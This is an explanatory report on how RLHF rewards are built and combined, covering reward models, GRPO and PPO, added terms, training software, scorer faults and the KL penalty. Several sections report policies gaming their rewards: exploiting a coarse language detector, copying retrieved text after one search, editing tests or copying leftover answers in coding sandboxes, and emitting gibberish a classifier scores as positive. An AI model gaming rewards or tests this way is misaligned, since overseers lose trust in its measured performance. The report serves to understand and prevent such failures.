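# Added reward terms in RLHF: how extra scores are combined with a reward model and what they change

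## How a reward model is trained and how its score changes a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its answers. People compare several answers to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Training shifts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers almost always add other terms to that score, such as a penalty for very long answers or a bonus for following a safety rule, and train the language model on the total.

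The Chinese company DeepSeek added one such number when it trained its reasoning model R1. An earlier version, R1-Zero, had learned only from automatic checks of its answers' correctness and format, and its written reasoning sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a response. To reduce this mixing, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) added to the reward the share of words in the reasoning that belonged to the target language. For example, reasoning with 900 of its 1,000 words in the right language adds 0.9 to the reward. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the term kept language consistency stable, whereas it declined steadily without the term. Scores stayed about the same on a maths benchmark and fell slightly on a coding benchmark. DeepSeek accepted the drop because people find the output easier to read.

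The effect of a 0.9 bonus depends on the other terms it is added to. In RLHF, the main one is the reward model's score.

### From demonstrations to comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known version of the recipe, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3, a model that predicted the next piece of web text, into the assistant InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, they wrote good answers to prompts and GPT-3 learned to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked the models' answers to about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from the rankings. In the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000 unlabeled ones and was trained using the reward model's score for each answer.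 The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

In *The Story of RLHF*, Wolfe explains that imitation alone makes human-written text more probable, which is a different goal from producing good answers. Comparisons target quality more directly, and people can compare answers that they could not have written. Developers also tend to repeat the cycle. Wolfe cites Meta's Llama 2, which went through five rounds, and an early Anthropic model that the company retrained weekly on fresh comparisons.

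In this report, the policy is the language model being trained. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy, usually saved just before reinforcement learning begins. Developers compare the two to measure how far the policy has drifted.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Nobody tells the reward model that an answer deserves a 7. Its training data record only that a person preferred answer A to answer B. To get from such choices to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that the chance of a preference depends on the gap between the scores:

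P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wide gap gives near certainty. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices that people really made as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss over all the pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

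Suppose the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.0. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Choosing B also leads to a stronger correction, because the size of the loss gradient for each score equals the predicted probability of the outcome that did not happen. That is 0.27 if the person chose A and 0.73 if the person chose B.

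Two of OpenAI's contractors also agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so the reward model is trained on noisy data and its scores are noisy too. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of contractors in the held-out group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for contractors in the training groups. This small drop suggests that the models had learned something more general than the habits of particular contractors, though they still got roughly three in ten of the held-out comparisons wrong.

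To save time, the same team had each contractor rank four to nine answers at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. These pairs overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. The team therefore processed all the pairs from one prompt together.

### Scores without a zero

Adding 100 to both scores in the example gives A 102 and B 101. The gap is still 1, so the prediction and the loss don't change. Only differences count, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so the loss does not determine where zero lies. Each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt, so a different constant could be added for each prompt without changing the loss. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore doesn't prove that the first answer is better.

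The lack of a fixed zero point in the reward model's score does little harm when a developer only adds another term, because training compares rewards with a baseline and a shared constant cancels out. It causes problems when a rule depends on the score's absolute value. For example, a rule might replace the preference score with 0 whenever an answer fails a safety check. If acceptable answers usually score around 3, failing the check lowers the reward. Subtracting 5 from all the reward model's scores leaves its loss unchanged, but acceptable answers then score around −2, so failing the check raises the reward. Rules that apply a threshold to the score or multiply it have the same problem.

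Developers therefore choose which quality level gets a score of 0. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged 0, so an answer that scores 0 is about as good as what a contractor would write. The earlier *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) set the average score of the starting model's answers to 0 and rescaled the scores to a variance of 1.

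The rescaling deals with a separate problem, which is that reward models from different training set-ups can have very different output ranges, as *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) notes. The paper's own runs, which used a fixed penalty for drift, were fairly robust to this. There is less reason to expect the same of a bonus like DeepSeek's, because a weight that works with one reward model may be far too strong or too weak with the next. For example, a language bonus that runs from 0 to 1 can reverse the order of two answers if their preference scores differ by 0.3, but not if they differ by 5.

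### The network, and other sources of scores

A reward model is a language model with a different output. An ordinary language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and ends in a layer that assigns a probability to every possible next token. Developers replace that layer with a head, a small linear layer that outputs a single number. The head takes as input the network's internal state at the last token, after the network has processed the prompt and the whole answer. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes the same design. The number scores the answer as a whole and doesn't show how each sentence affected the score. The reward model can also be much smaller than the policy. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for its 175-billion-parameter policy, partly because training a reward model of the larger size could be unstable.

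Scores can also come from a verifier, a program that checks an answer against a known result or a set of tests. For maths problems, DeepSeek's verifier gives a score of 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not, so zero has a natural meaning here. DeepSeek used such rules rather than learned reward models for all of R1's reasoning tasks, because it had observed that models tend to exploit learned scores in large-scale training.

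A judge is a language model that grades answers according to written instructions. It can supply the reward directly or replace the people who compare answers, so the "human feedback" in RLHF may not come directly from humans. DeepSeek trained R1's helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by another of its models. That model judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers randomised to cancel any preference for the first answer, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear average difference. According to Lambert, prompted judges have tended to do worse than trained reward models on tests of how well they predict preferences.

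### From a score to an update

During reinforcement learning the policy produces an answer, or in longer tasks a whole sequence of actions. This is a rollout. The training code scores it, subtracts a baseline (roughly, the score one would have expected) and obtains the advantage. The update then follows a simple rule:

change in the policy's weights ∝ A × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y | x) the probability that the policy gives to that answer, and A the advantage. Moving the weights along the gradient, ∇ log π(y | x), makes the answer more probable. A positive advantage moves the weights in that direction, a negative one moves them in the opposite direction, and the size of the advantage scales the step.

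Without a baseline, training would reinforce all three answers with scores of 6, 7 and 8, and the policy would learn which is best only from small differences between large updates. Subtracting a baseline of 7 gives advantages of −1, 0 and 1. Lambert shows that subtracting a baseline of this kind leaves the average update unchanged and makes individual updates less noisy.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, gets its baseline from a second network, the critic, which predicts at every token the reward still to come. If its prediction rises from 2.0 to 2.4 after a certain token, that token gets a positive advantage, so PPO can give different parts of one answer different credit. PPO also limits each update. It computes the ratio of each token's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that wrote the rollout. Once that ratio has moved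 beyond a set margin in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further doesn't improve the objective. The critic adds a lot of memory and compute because it is usually about as large as the policy. Accurate predictions are also hard to learn, since the reward model's score arrives only at the end. Long chains of reasoning make this harder, because the policy may later revise what it wrote early on.

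Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in that work, 16 for R1) and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. In DeepSeek's own comparison on maths problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting, but nearly as well after careful tuning. The main reasons to use GRPO are therefore that it takes less compute and is easier to run.

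Suppose the policy answers a maths problem four times, and only the first answer is correct. The first answer gets a reward of 1 and the other three get 0. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) also uses 0-or-1 rewards.

| Rollout | Reward | Reward − mean (0.25) | Advantage (÷ 0.433) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
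| 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The update makes the correct answer more probable and the other three less so. Adding 100 to every reward or multiplying every reward by ten would not change the update. If all four answers were correct, their rewards would be equal and every advantage would be zero. Rewards of 0.76, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.75 produce exactly the advantages in the table, because GRPO scales a difference of 0.01 to the same size as the difference between right and wrong. Even a small added term can therefore steer the update when the main score is tied.

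### KL divergence

Developers need a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and the usual one is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Take the answers that the policy now produces, ask how much more probable each is under the policy than under the reference model, and average the logarithm of that ratio:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) × log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

The KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is zero if they give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the reference model gives each 50% while the policy gives them 80% and 20%. The divergence is 0.8 × log(1.6) + 0.2 × log(0.4), or about 0.19. Swapping the two models gives 0.22, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Real text has far too many possible answers to compute the full sum, so training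 code estimates it from rollouts. Developers commonly subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward to discourage the policy from drifting away from the reference model.

### The reward as a sum

With these pieces the reward for an answer takes the general form

R(x, y) = r(x, y) + w₁f₁(x, y) + w₂f₂(x, y) + …

where r is the preference score, each f is an added term and each w is its weight, negative if the term is a penalty. In maths and coding a verifier's score often takes the place of r. Some rewards do not fit a plain sum. A gate, for example, pays one term only if another has reached a threshold.

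The formula allows different versions of the language bonus. DeepSeek used the share of words in the target language, with a weight of 1. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) adds the same kind of share to a correctness reward with an adjustable weight, and also tries a flat bonus of 0.5 for answers that are mostly in the target language and long enough. The length condition prevents very short answers in the right language from receiving the bonus. The French company Mistral, in *Magistral* (2025), added a flat 0.1 when a classifier detected the same language throughout. It also translated a tenth of its English problems into other languages, and reported little language mixing and no loss on reasoning tasks.

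### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the training reward in ways that do not improve, or even damage, what the reward was meant to measure. It can happen with the preference score itself. When DeepSeek trained against its helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on competitive programming problems fell, a pattern researchers call over-optimisation. DeepSeek responded by using preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage.

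Added reward terms can also be exploited. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examines M-Thinker, a training method that runs an off-the-shelf language detector over the whole response and gives a bonus if it detects the target language. M-Thinker also adds a score from a stronger model that judges how well the reasoning aligns across languages. Trained on both terms, the policy often produced poor reasoning full of English and Chinese words, with what appeared to be just enough of the target language to satisfy the detector. This is probably because the policy reasons better in English and Chinese, so using those languages raised the judge's score, while a little of the target language was enough to earn the bonus. A similar yes-or-no language reward had worked largely as intended in another method, RLC-RL. Its detector was just as coarse, but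 in M-Thinker the judge's score gave the policy a reason to exploit the detector.

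## The software that computes the reward during training

Code computes the reward, and the policy learns from whatever number that code returns. Developers often start from an open-source library, such as TRL (from Hugging Face) or verl (which began at ByteDance), and add their own scoring functions.

### One training step

Training repeats a cycle, called a step, hundreds or thousands of times. The trainer draws a batch of prompts from a dataset, which also contains data for the scorers, such as reference answers or tests. It sends the prompts to an inference engine, a program that holds a copy of the policy and generates text quickly. For each prompt, the engine returns several rollouts (eight by default in TRL), each as a list of tokens with their probabilities. The scorers receive the rollouts and return numbers, which the trainer combines into one reward per rollout. The trainer then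 turns the rewards into advantages, updates the policy and copies the updated policy back to the engine.

```
repeat for each training step:
    prompts  = sample(dataset)                # with reference answers, tests
    rollouts = engine.generate(prompts, n=8)  # text, tokens, probabilities

    for each rollout i:
        for each scorer k:
            s[i,k] = scorer_k(prompt, text, reference, metadata)
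        R[i] = sum over k of w[k] * s[i,k]
        log(text, s[i], R[i], scorer versions)

    for each group of rollouts from one prompt:
        A[i] = (R[i] - mean(R)) / std(R)

    policy.update(rollouts, A)
    engine.load(policy)
```

The separate scores affect the policy only through the total R. If one rollout gains 0.2 from a format check and another in the same group gains 0.2 from a better answer, the update weights the two gains equally.

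Ding explains in *Reward Loop*, the guide to verl's default reward code, that a reward model normally shares its processors with the policy, so it starts scoring only when every rollout in the batch has finished. A simple rule, or a reward model with its own processors, can score each rollout as soon as it ends.

The last line of the loop can fail without an error message. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed runs on small budgets, lists a TRL fault in which the engine kept its old copy of the policy after a memory-saving sleep. The reward did not change because the updates never reached the rollouts.

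In long agent tasks, the software may split one rollout into several training rows. A plain average over rows then gives a rollout with five rows five times the influence of a rollout with one. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a review of 301 studies on operating this kind of training, reports that Agent Lightning v1.0 avoids this imbalance by computing advantages and normalising the loss per rollout.

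### How a user adds a term

In TRL, users add a reward term by writing a Python function. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the function receives the prompts, the answers as text and as tokens, the current state of training, and every other column of the dataset. It must return a list with one number per answer. To combine several terms, users pass a list of functions and a list of weights, which default to 1, and TRL computes the weighted sum. By default, TRL adds the scores before normalising the total, but a setting reverses that order.

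In verl, the scoring function receives the dataset's name, the text of the answer, the reference answer and a dictionary of extra information. It can return a single number or a dictionary. If it returns a dictionary, verl uses the "score" entry as the reward and logs the other entries. Users can combine several reward terms inside this function. Bigger changes require a new reward manager, the component that calls the function. Switching between the built-in managers can also add a term, because one of them penalizes overlong answers.

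The ms-swift library also accepts reward models as plug-ins. A plug-in receives each conversation and the other dataset columns, and returns the scores. An example command in SWIFT's *Reward Model* combines a format function, a 3-billion-parameter judge and a trained reward model with weights of 0.1, 1 and 1. SWIFT matches weights to scorers by position, with functions first and reward models after them, which makes it easy to give a scorer the wrong weight. If a user adds a length function but puts its weight, 0.2, at the end of the list, the length function gets a weight of 1 and the trained reward model gets 0.2. VeRL-Omni's *Using an External HTTP Scorer Service* shows a safer layout for a related library, which lists each weight under its scorer's name.

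Large judges usually run as a separate service. The scoring function puts the question and the answer into a prompt, sends it to the judge's address, and extracts a number from the reply. In verl the address belongs to a router, which spreads requests over several copies of the judge. Code written by the policy has to run in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the system. The function sends the program and the tests to the sandbox and converts the returned output and exit status to a score. Ding recommends asynchronous functions for both cases, so that the software can work on other answers while it waits for a reply.

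OpenRLHF accepts a custom reward function for single answers and a custom agent function for tasks with several turns. Zhang and colleagues compared 14 frameworks and credit NVIDIA's NeMo RL, like TRL and verl, with mechanisms for running verifiers and composing rewards. They credit none of the 14 with mechanisms for managing learned scorers, such as calibrating them or handling their uncertainty. Users can therefore add a judge to the reward easily, but they have to check for themselves whether its scores are reliable.

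### A five-part reward for a search agent

Verma describes a run in which a reward with several terms went wrong. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, answered factual questions with the help of a search tool over Wikipedia. Its main score was F1, which measures the overlap in words between the final answer and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. A policy can raise F1 by getting better at guessing from memory, so Verma added four terms for how the agent worked:

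R = F1 + w_g × grounding − w_c × cost − w_r × redundancy − w_a × action penalty

The grounding term measured how much of the answer's wording appeared in the retrieved passages. The cost term rose with the number of tool calls, the redundancy term rose with the similarity between queries, and the action penalty rose with malformed tool calls. The verl function received only the transcript text and the reference answer, so it had to parse the transcript to recover the queries and passages.

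Each term counted toward the reward whether or not the answer was correct. At step 500, the policy's exact-match accuracy on held-out questions averaged about 26.8%. By step 1,000, it had fallen to about 19.9%, while the training score had risen to about 0.50 and grounding was about 88%. Around step 1,302, the outputs reached the length limit and training collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

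The run's figures show only about one query per question at step 1,000. That fits a strategy of searching once, answering with words from the passage, and stopping better than it fits Verma's explanation that the policy had learned to search a lot and produce grounded-looking answers. Searching once earns the grounding reward and keeps resource use and redundancy low, but it fails on questions that need two facts from two searches. Zhang and colleagues report a similar shortcut found by Sun and Kazakov, in which a policy could earn a reward for mentioning retrieved entities by making one tool call and copying an entity.

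Verma replaced the sum with a gated reward:

R = F1 + F1 × sigmoid(F1) × (w_g × grounding − w_c × cost − w_r × redundancy − w_a × action penalty)

The factor F1 × sigmoid(F1) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.17 at an F1 of 0.3, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Suppose a wrong answer comes from a tidy search whose four side terms add up to 0.4, and a partly right answer with an F1 of 0.3 comes from a messy search whose side terms add up to −0.2. The old reward is 0.4 for the wrong answer and 0.1 for the partly right one, so the wrong answer scores higher. The gated reward multiplies the side terms by the factor before adding them to F1, so the wrong answer gets 0 and the partly right one gets about 0.27.

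It is less clear how much the gate helped. Verma reran the ungated sum as a control, and that run did not collapse, though its results declined and were worse than the gated run's. The missing gate therefore can't fully explain the original collapse. The side terms seem to have been useful, because a run on F1 alone collapsed into repeated tool calls and Verma stopped it at around step 600. Tests that remove one side term at a time are unfinished. The final accuracy is also in doubt, because two evaluations of the same model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not reconciled them.

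When F1 is 0, the gate removes the penalties as well as the rewards, so a wrong answer after twenty searches is penalized no more than a wrong answer after one. For web agents, Verma recommends leaving the penalties for malformed actions, unsafe actions and loops outside the gate. On very hard tasks, nearly every answer has an F1 of 0, so the model learns almost nothing from the side terms.

### Parser errors

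The accuracy of Verma's side terms depended on the parser used to compute them. A parser that sees only text cannot distinguish a passage the search tool returned from one the policy wrote in the same format, so a policy could in principle invent evidence for its answer. TRL can avoid this by passing the scorer the environment object, which records what happened during the rollout.

Even a parser for final answers can get simple cases wrong. One sample scorer in Hugging Face's documentation reads the answer inside a LaTeX box only up to the first closing brace. If the policy writes one half as a LaTeX fraction, the scorer cuts it off after the numerator and gives the correct answer a score of 0. It also compares answers as strings, so "12.0" does not match "12". Training with such a scorer would teach the policy to prefer certain ways of writing numbers.

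Verma found a related fault in an evaluation of a maths model. The model often hit the 512-token limit while still reasoning, so a fallback rule extracted an intermediate number as its answer. After Verma raised the limit, turned off reasoning mode and made extraction strict, the trained model scored 90.5% and the untrained one 89.5%, a difference well within the noise for 200 questions. Verma now asks the model to put its answer in a fixed place, doesn't guess if the answer is missing, and compares answers as values instead of strings.

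Whether an added term helps can depend on the quality of its scorer. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments by Yao and colleagues with a reward for citing visual evidence. The term made reward hacking worse when a keyword check verified the evidence, but a corresponding term helped in a setting where a model that can process images was the judge.

### Failures that count as zero

Scorers sometimes crash or take too long. In one of verl's reward managers, which scores answers one after another, a single slow call can block the whole training loop. If the optional time limit is set, an answer that takes too long to score gets a reward of 0 and the manager moves on. Some of these answers are long and degenerate and deserve a 0, but others may be correct and slow to check.

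Suppose all four answers to a maths problem are correct, but the scorer times out on one and gives it 0 instead of 1. GRPO then gives that answer an advantage of −1.73, exactly as if it were the only wrong one. Hugging Face's sample scorers for maths and code use a different scale, with 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If a timeout counts as 0 on that scale, a policy gets a higher reward for stalling the scorer on problems it cannot solve than for answering them wrongly.

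TRL lets a scorer return "None" for prompts to which it doesn't apply, and leaves that scorer out of the sum. This works well when a dataset mixes maths and code. But if only one rollout in a group gets a "None", leaving out the term has the same effect as adding 0, which puts that rollout at a disadvantage whenever the others received positive scores. In the documentation's example, the dataset labels programming tasks "code" but the scorer checks for "coding", so the scorer would return "None" for all of them and the policy would learn nothing from them.

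Zhang and colleagues distinguish a valid negative result from a check that itself failed. They cite AgentCPM-Explore, which drops rollouts from training when an environment fault makes it impossible to attribute the outcome to the agent. The sample judge client in SWIFT's documentation is stricter and raises an error if it cannot connect to the judge.

### Changes to the judge and to the text it receives

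A judge that runs as a separate service can change while the training code stays the same. Ding's sample function takes the last paragraph of the judge's reply, converts it to a whole number, and returns 0 if there is any error. If a new version of the judge wrote "Score: 8" instead of "8", every answer would get a 0. Under GRPO, even a small format bonus would then determine the whole update.

A uniform shift in the scores cancels out, but a judge that ranks the answers differently changes what the policy learns. This is harder to notice because the average score can stay the same. AgentOmnia, another system in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, has a check that is useful before switching reward models. It compares candidate models with reference judgements within each group and counts how often a model would give an advantage the wrong sign.

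The scorer may also get the wrong text. When a rollout consists of several separate outputs, verl's default managers score only the last one, so a penalty for misusing a tool would miss any misuse in earlier outputs. Scoring too much text can also do harm. Google reported in October 2026 that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been applied to a model's written reasoning. A coding agent that can edit the tests can change its own score, and one that finds leftover answers in the sandbox can copy them. Zhang and colleagues describe DSec, a sandbox system that limits access to files and networks for this reason.

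### Logging each term

If the logs contain only the total reward, most of these faults look like normal training. In Verma's run, for example, the total rose while accuracy fell. TRL records the mean and spread of each reward function separately, along with the share of rollouts whose group had no variation in reward. If a judge started returning only zeros, its mean and spread would immediately show it.

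Even with separate averages, developers can't see how the policy earned each score. Verma recommends saving each rollout's full text, tool calls, score for each term, and markers for truncation and parser errors, or at least saving a sample of rollouts if there are too many to keep. Each record should also include the versions of the reward code and parser. Developers can then rescore old rollouts with a corrected scorer to find which rewards were wrong, without repeating the run.

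## The penalty for drifting from the starting model

The KL penalty is the oldest added term in RLHF. It lowers the reward when the policy gives its answers a much higher probability than the reference model would. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used it in 2026, although many developers who train reasoning models with verifiers have weakened or dropped it. With the penalty, training maximises

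J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over prompts and the policy's own answers, and β sets the price of drift.

### Origin

Natasha Jaques and colleagues proposed a penalty of this kind in 2017 for models that generate sequences. OpenAI applied it to training from human feedback in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, which trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive tone. In one experiment without the penalty, the reward came from a classifier that estimated how positive a text was, and the policy learned to follow every passage with the same string of exclamation marks and repeated words such as "easily". The classifier rated this gibberish 99.97% likely to be positive. Adding a bonus for varied output did not help.

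OpenAI gave three reasons for the penalty. It encourages varied output, and it keeps the policy close to text on which the reward model's scores are valid. It was also part of the task, because the contractors judged only style and OpenAI relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Choosing β was difficult because runs with the same β but different random seeds could drift by very different amounts. In some experiments, OpenAI therefore set a target for the divergence and adjusted β automatically by up to 2% per update, raising it if the policy had drifted too far and lowering it if the policy had not drifted far enough. The target for positive text was 10 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). At 10 nats, a typical answer is about e^10, or 22,000, times more probable under the policy than under the reference model.

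InstructGPT used the same penalty, with the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference. Scores on some public benchmarks still fell, so OpenAI also included ordinary next-word training on the original pretraining text in the updates.

### The policy that maximises the penalised reward

The objective has an exact solution, which shows how β and the reward trade off. For a single prompt, the definition of the divergence gives

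J(π) = Σ_y π(y) × [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns this into

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) × log( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) ) )

The product π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not sum to 1 over all the answers. Dividing it by its sum, Z, gives a distribution π*, and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

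The policy has no influence on Z, so the best it can do is bring the divergence to zero by matching π*:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Suppose the starting model gives answer A a probability of 0.9 and answer B a probability of 0.1, and the rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B. At β = 0.5, B's weight is 0.1 × e^2, or 0.74, and A's is still 0.9. B's probability is therefore 0.74 / 1.64, or about 0.45, so the starting model's preference for A still matters a lot. At β = 0.1, B's probability is above 0.999, and that preference hardly matters.

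If a length penalty lowers B's reward by 0.5, B's probability drops to about 0.23 at β = 0.5, but only to about 0.94 at β = 0.1.

### What a weight means when there is a KL penalty

The exponential turns sums into products, so an added term f with weight w multiplies an answer's odds by

e^(w × f / β)

relative to an answer for which f is 0. In the example, the length penalty multiplies B's odds by e^(−1) at β = 0.5, which is a cut of 63%. At β = 0.1 the factor is e^(−5), a much deeper cut, but B's odds were over 2,000 to 1 before it.

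The effect of a reward term's weight therefore depends on β. Halving β doubles the exponent of every term, including the preference score. If two answers differ by 0.2 on a language bonus, the bonus multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by 7.4 at β = 0.1 and by almost 500 million at β = 0.01.

The same formula shows how much the penalty can protect against reward hacking. Suppose a policy can pass a coding test by solving the problem or by exploiting a bug in the test, and the starting model solves the problem 999 times as often. If both routes earn the same reward, the best policy keeps the ratio of 999 to 1. If an added term gives the exploit 0.5 more reward, the ratio falls to about 7 to 1 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.05, the exploit becomes about 22 times as common as the real solution. The penalty discourages hacks that were rare in the starting model, but it also discourages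 good answers that were equally rare.

These figures describe the end point of training, which real runs often don't reach. In OpenAI's sentiment experiment, the policy's reward was still well below the theoretical best after two million sampled continuations.

### Where to put the penalty

Training code estimates the divergence from the tokens in each rollout. Let u be the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's. The two common estimators are

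K1 = −log u

K3 = u − 1 − log u

K1 is the log ratio from the definition. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) attributes the use of K1 to InstructGPT and the use of K3 to DeepSeekMath. K1 and K3 both have the right average, because u − 1 averages to zero over the policy's own samples. Unlike K1, K3 is never negative for a single token, and it usually varies less. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives this as the reason to prefer K3.

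Either estimate can go in the reward or in the loss. The code can subtract it from the reward, as InstructGPT did at every token. The estimate is then a fixed number that raises or lowers the reward for the sampled tokens. Or the code can put the estimate in the loss, as GRPO does, and differentiate it directly with respect to the policy's weights.

The choice matters because an estimator with the right average can still have the wrong gradient. K1 in the loss is the clearest case. The reference model is frozen, so the gradient of K1 is just ∇ log π, and its average over the policy's samples is

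Σ_y π(y) × ∇ log π(y) = Σ_y ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ_y π(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

Because the probabilities always sum to 1, K1 in the loss adds noise but, on average, does not pull the model towards the reference model.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared all four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition maths problems, with a verifier as the reward and β between 0.05 and 1. The table shows their results beside the average pull in the two-answer example from the definition of the KL divergence, where the policy's probabilities have moved from 50% each to 80% and 20%. Positive numbers are a pull back towards the reference model, and the correct value is 0.22.

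| Estimator and place | Average pull in the example | Correct gradient on average? | Training runs of Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.22 | Yes | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | No | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.08 | No | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | 0.30 | No | Stable |

The negative number for K3 in the reward may explain why those runs collapsed. In the example, K3 is 0.10 for the common answer and 0.58 for the rare one. The policy already produces the rare answer too seldom, and the larger penalty makes it rarer still. K1 has the opposite effect because it is negative for the rare answer and so acts as a bonus.

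Using the K3 estimate of KL divergence as a loss term gives a biased gradient, but one that still moves the model back toward the starting model. Shah and colleagues show that this gradient matches that of the token-by-token KL divergence with the two models swapped, which may explain why training stays stable.

K1 in the reward did better than K3 in the loss, the other stable version. At β = 0.05, its scores with Qwen were on average 6% higher in relative terms on two maths tests, and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were not part of training. With Llama, the gain was larger on maths (16%) than on the science questions (4%). The team measured the entropy and drift of the trained policies but could not explain the advantage.

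This comparison shows which version of the penalty works better, but not that a penalty helps. Scores fell as β rose, and in another experiment, on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, the run without a penalty did best. The penalty was more useful when the policy learned from stale rollouts, which large training systems often use to save time. On arithmetic puzzles, where rollouts could come from versions of the policy 5, 10 or 20 updates old, training was unstable without a penalty but stable with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss.

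DeepSeek has since changed its own estimator. When K3 is in the loss, its gradient grows with u, so it becomes huge when the policy gives very little probability to a token that is likely under the reference model. If the reference model gives a token 50% and the policy gives it 0.1%, u is 500 and the weight on that token is about 500. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how such updates made training noisy and degraded the samples. The fix multiplies K3 by the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the rollout. When the two policies are the same, this reduces the weight in the example from about 500 to log 500, or 6.2.

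The original form of GRPO divides the rewards by the group's standard deviation but doesn't rescale the penalty in the loss, so the effective β relative to the raw rewards is β times that standard deviation. If one answer in four is correct, β is multiplied by 0.43. If the rewards are 0.76, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.75, it is multiplied by 0.0043, so the penalty is weakest on the prompts where the differences in reward are least meaningful. DeepSeek-V3.2 no longer divides by the standard deviation.

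### Reward errors with heavy tails

Even a correctly computed penalty can fail if the reward model occasionally makes very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the sum of true quality and an error. It shows that the reward a policy can gain from the error alone, while staying close to the reference model, depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

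They prove that with a heavy-tailed reward, some policy achieves an average reward as high as one likes with a divergence as close to zero as one likes. The proof constructs such a policy. It behaves like the reference model almost always, but with probability c/t it produces an answer whose reward exceeds t. These rare answers add about c to the average reward, however large t is. What changes with t is the cost in divergence, which is roughly

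(c/t) × log( (c/t) / q(t) )

where q(t) is how often the reference model produces such answers.

With c = 10 and a heavy tail, q(t) = 1/t², the policy at t = 1,000 produces an extreme answer 1% of the time instead of once in a million. This raises the average reward by about 10, with a divergence of about 0.08. At t = 1,000,000 the gain is the same, and the divergence is only 0.00015. With a light tail, q(t) = e^(−t), extreme answers are so rare that the same gain at t = 1,000 requires a divergence of about 10, and larger values of t do not reduce it.

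If the error is heavy-tailed and true quality is light-tailed, quality barely changes, because the policy stays almost identical to the reference model. Developers' usual monitoring would show reward rising sharply and almost no drift. If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then quality under the best policy rises without limit as β shrinks.

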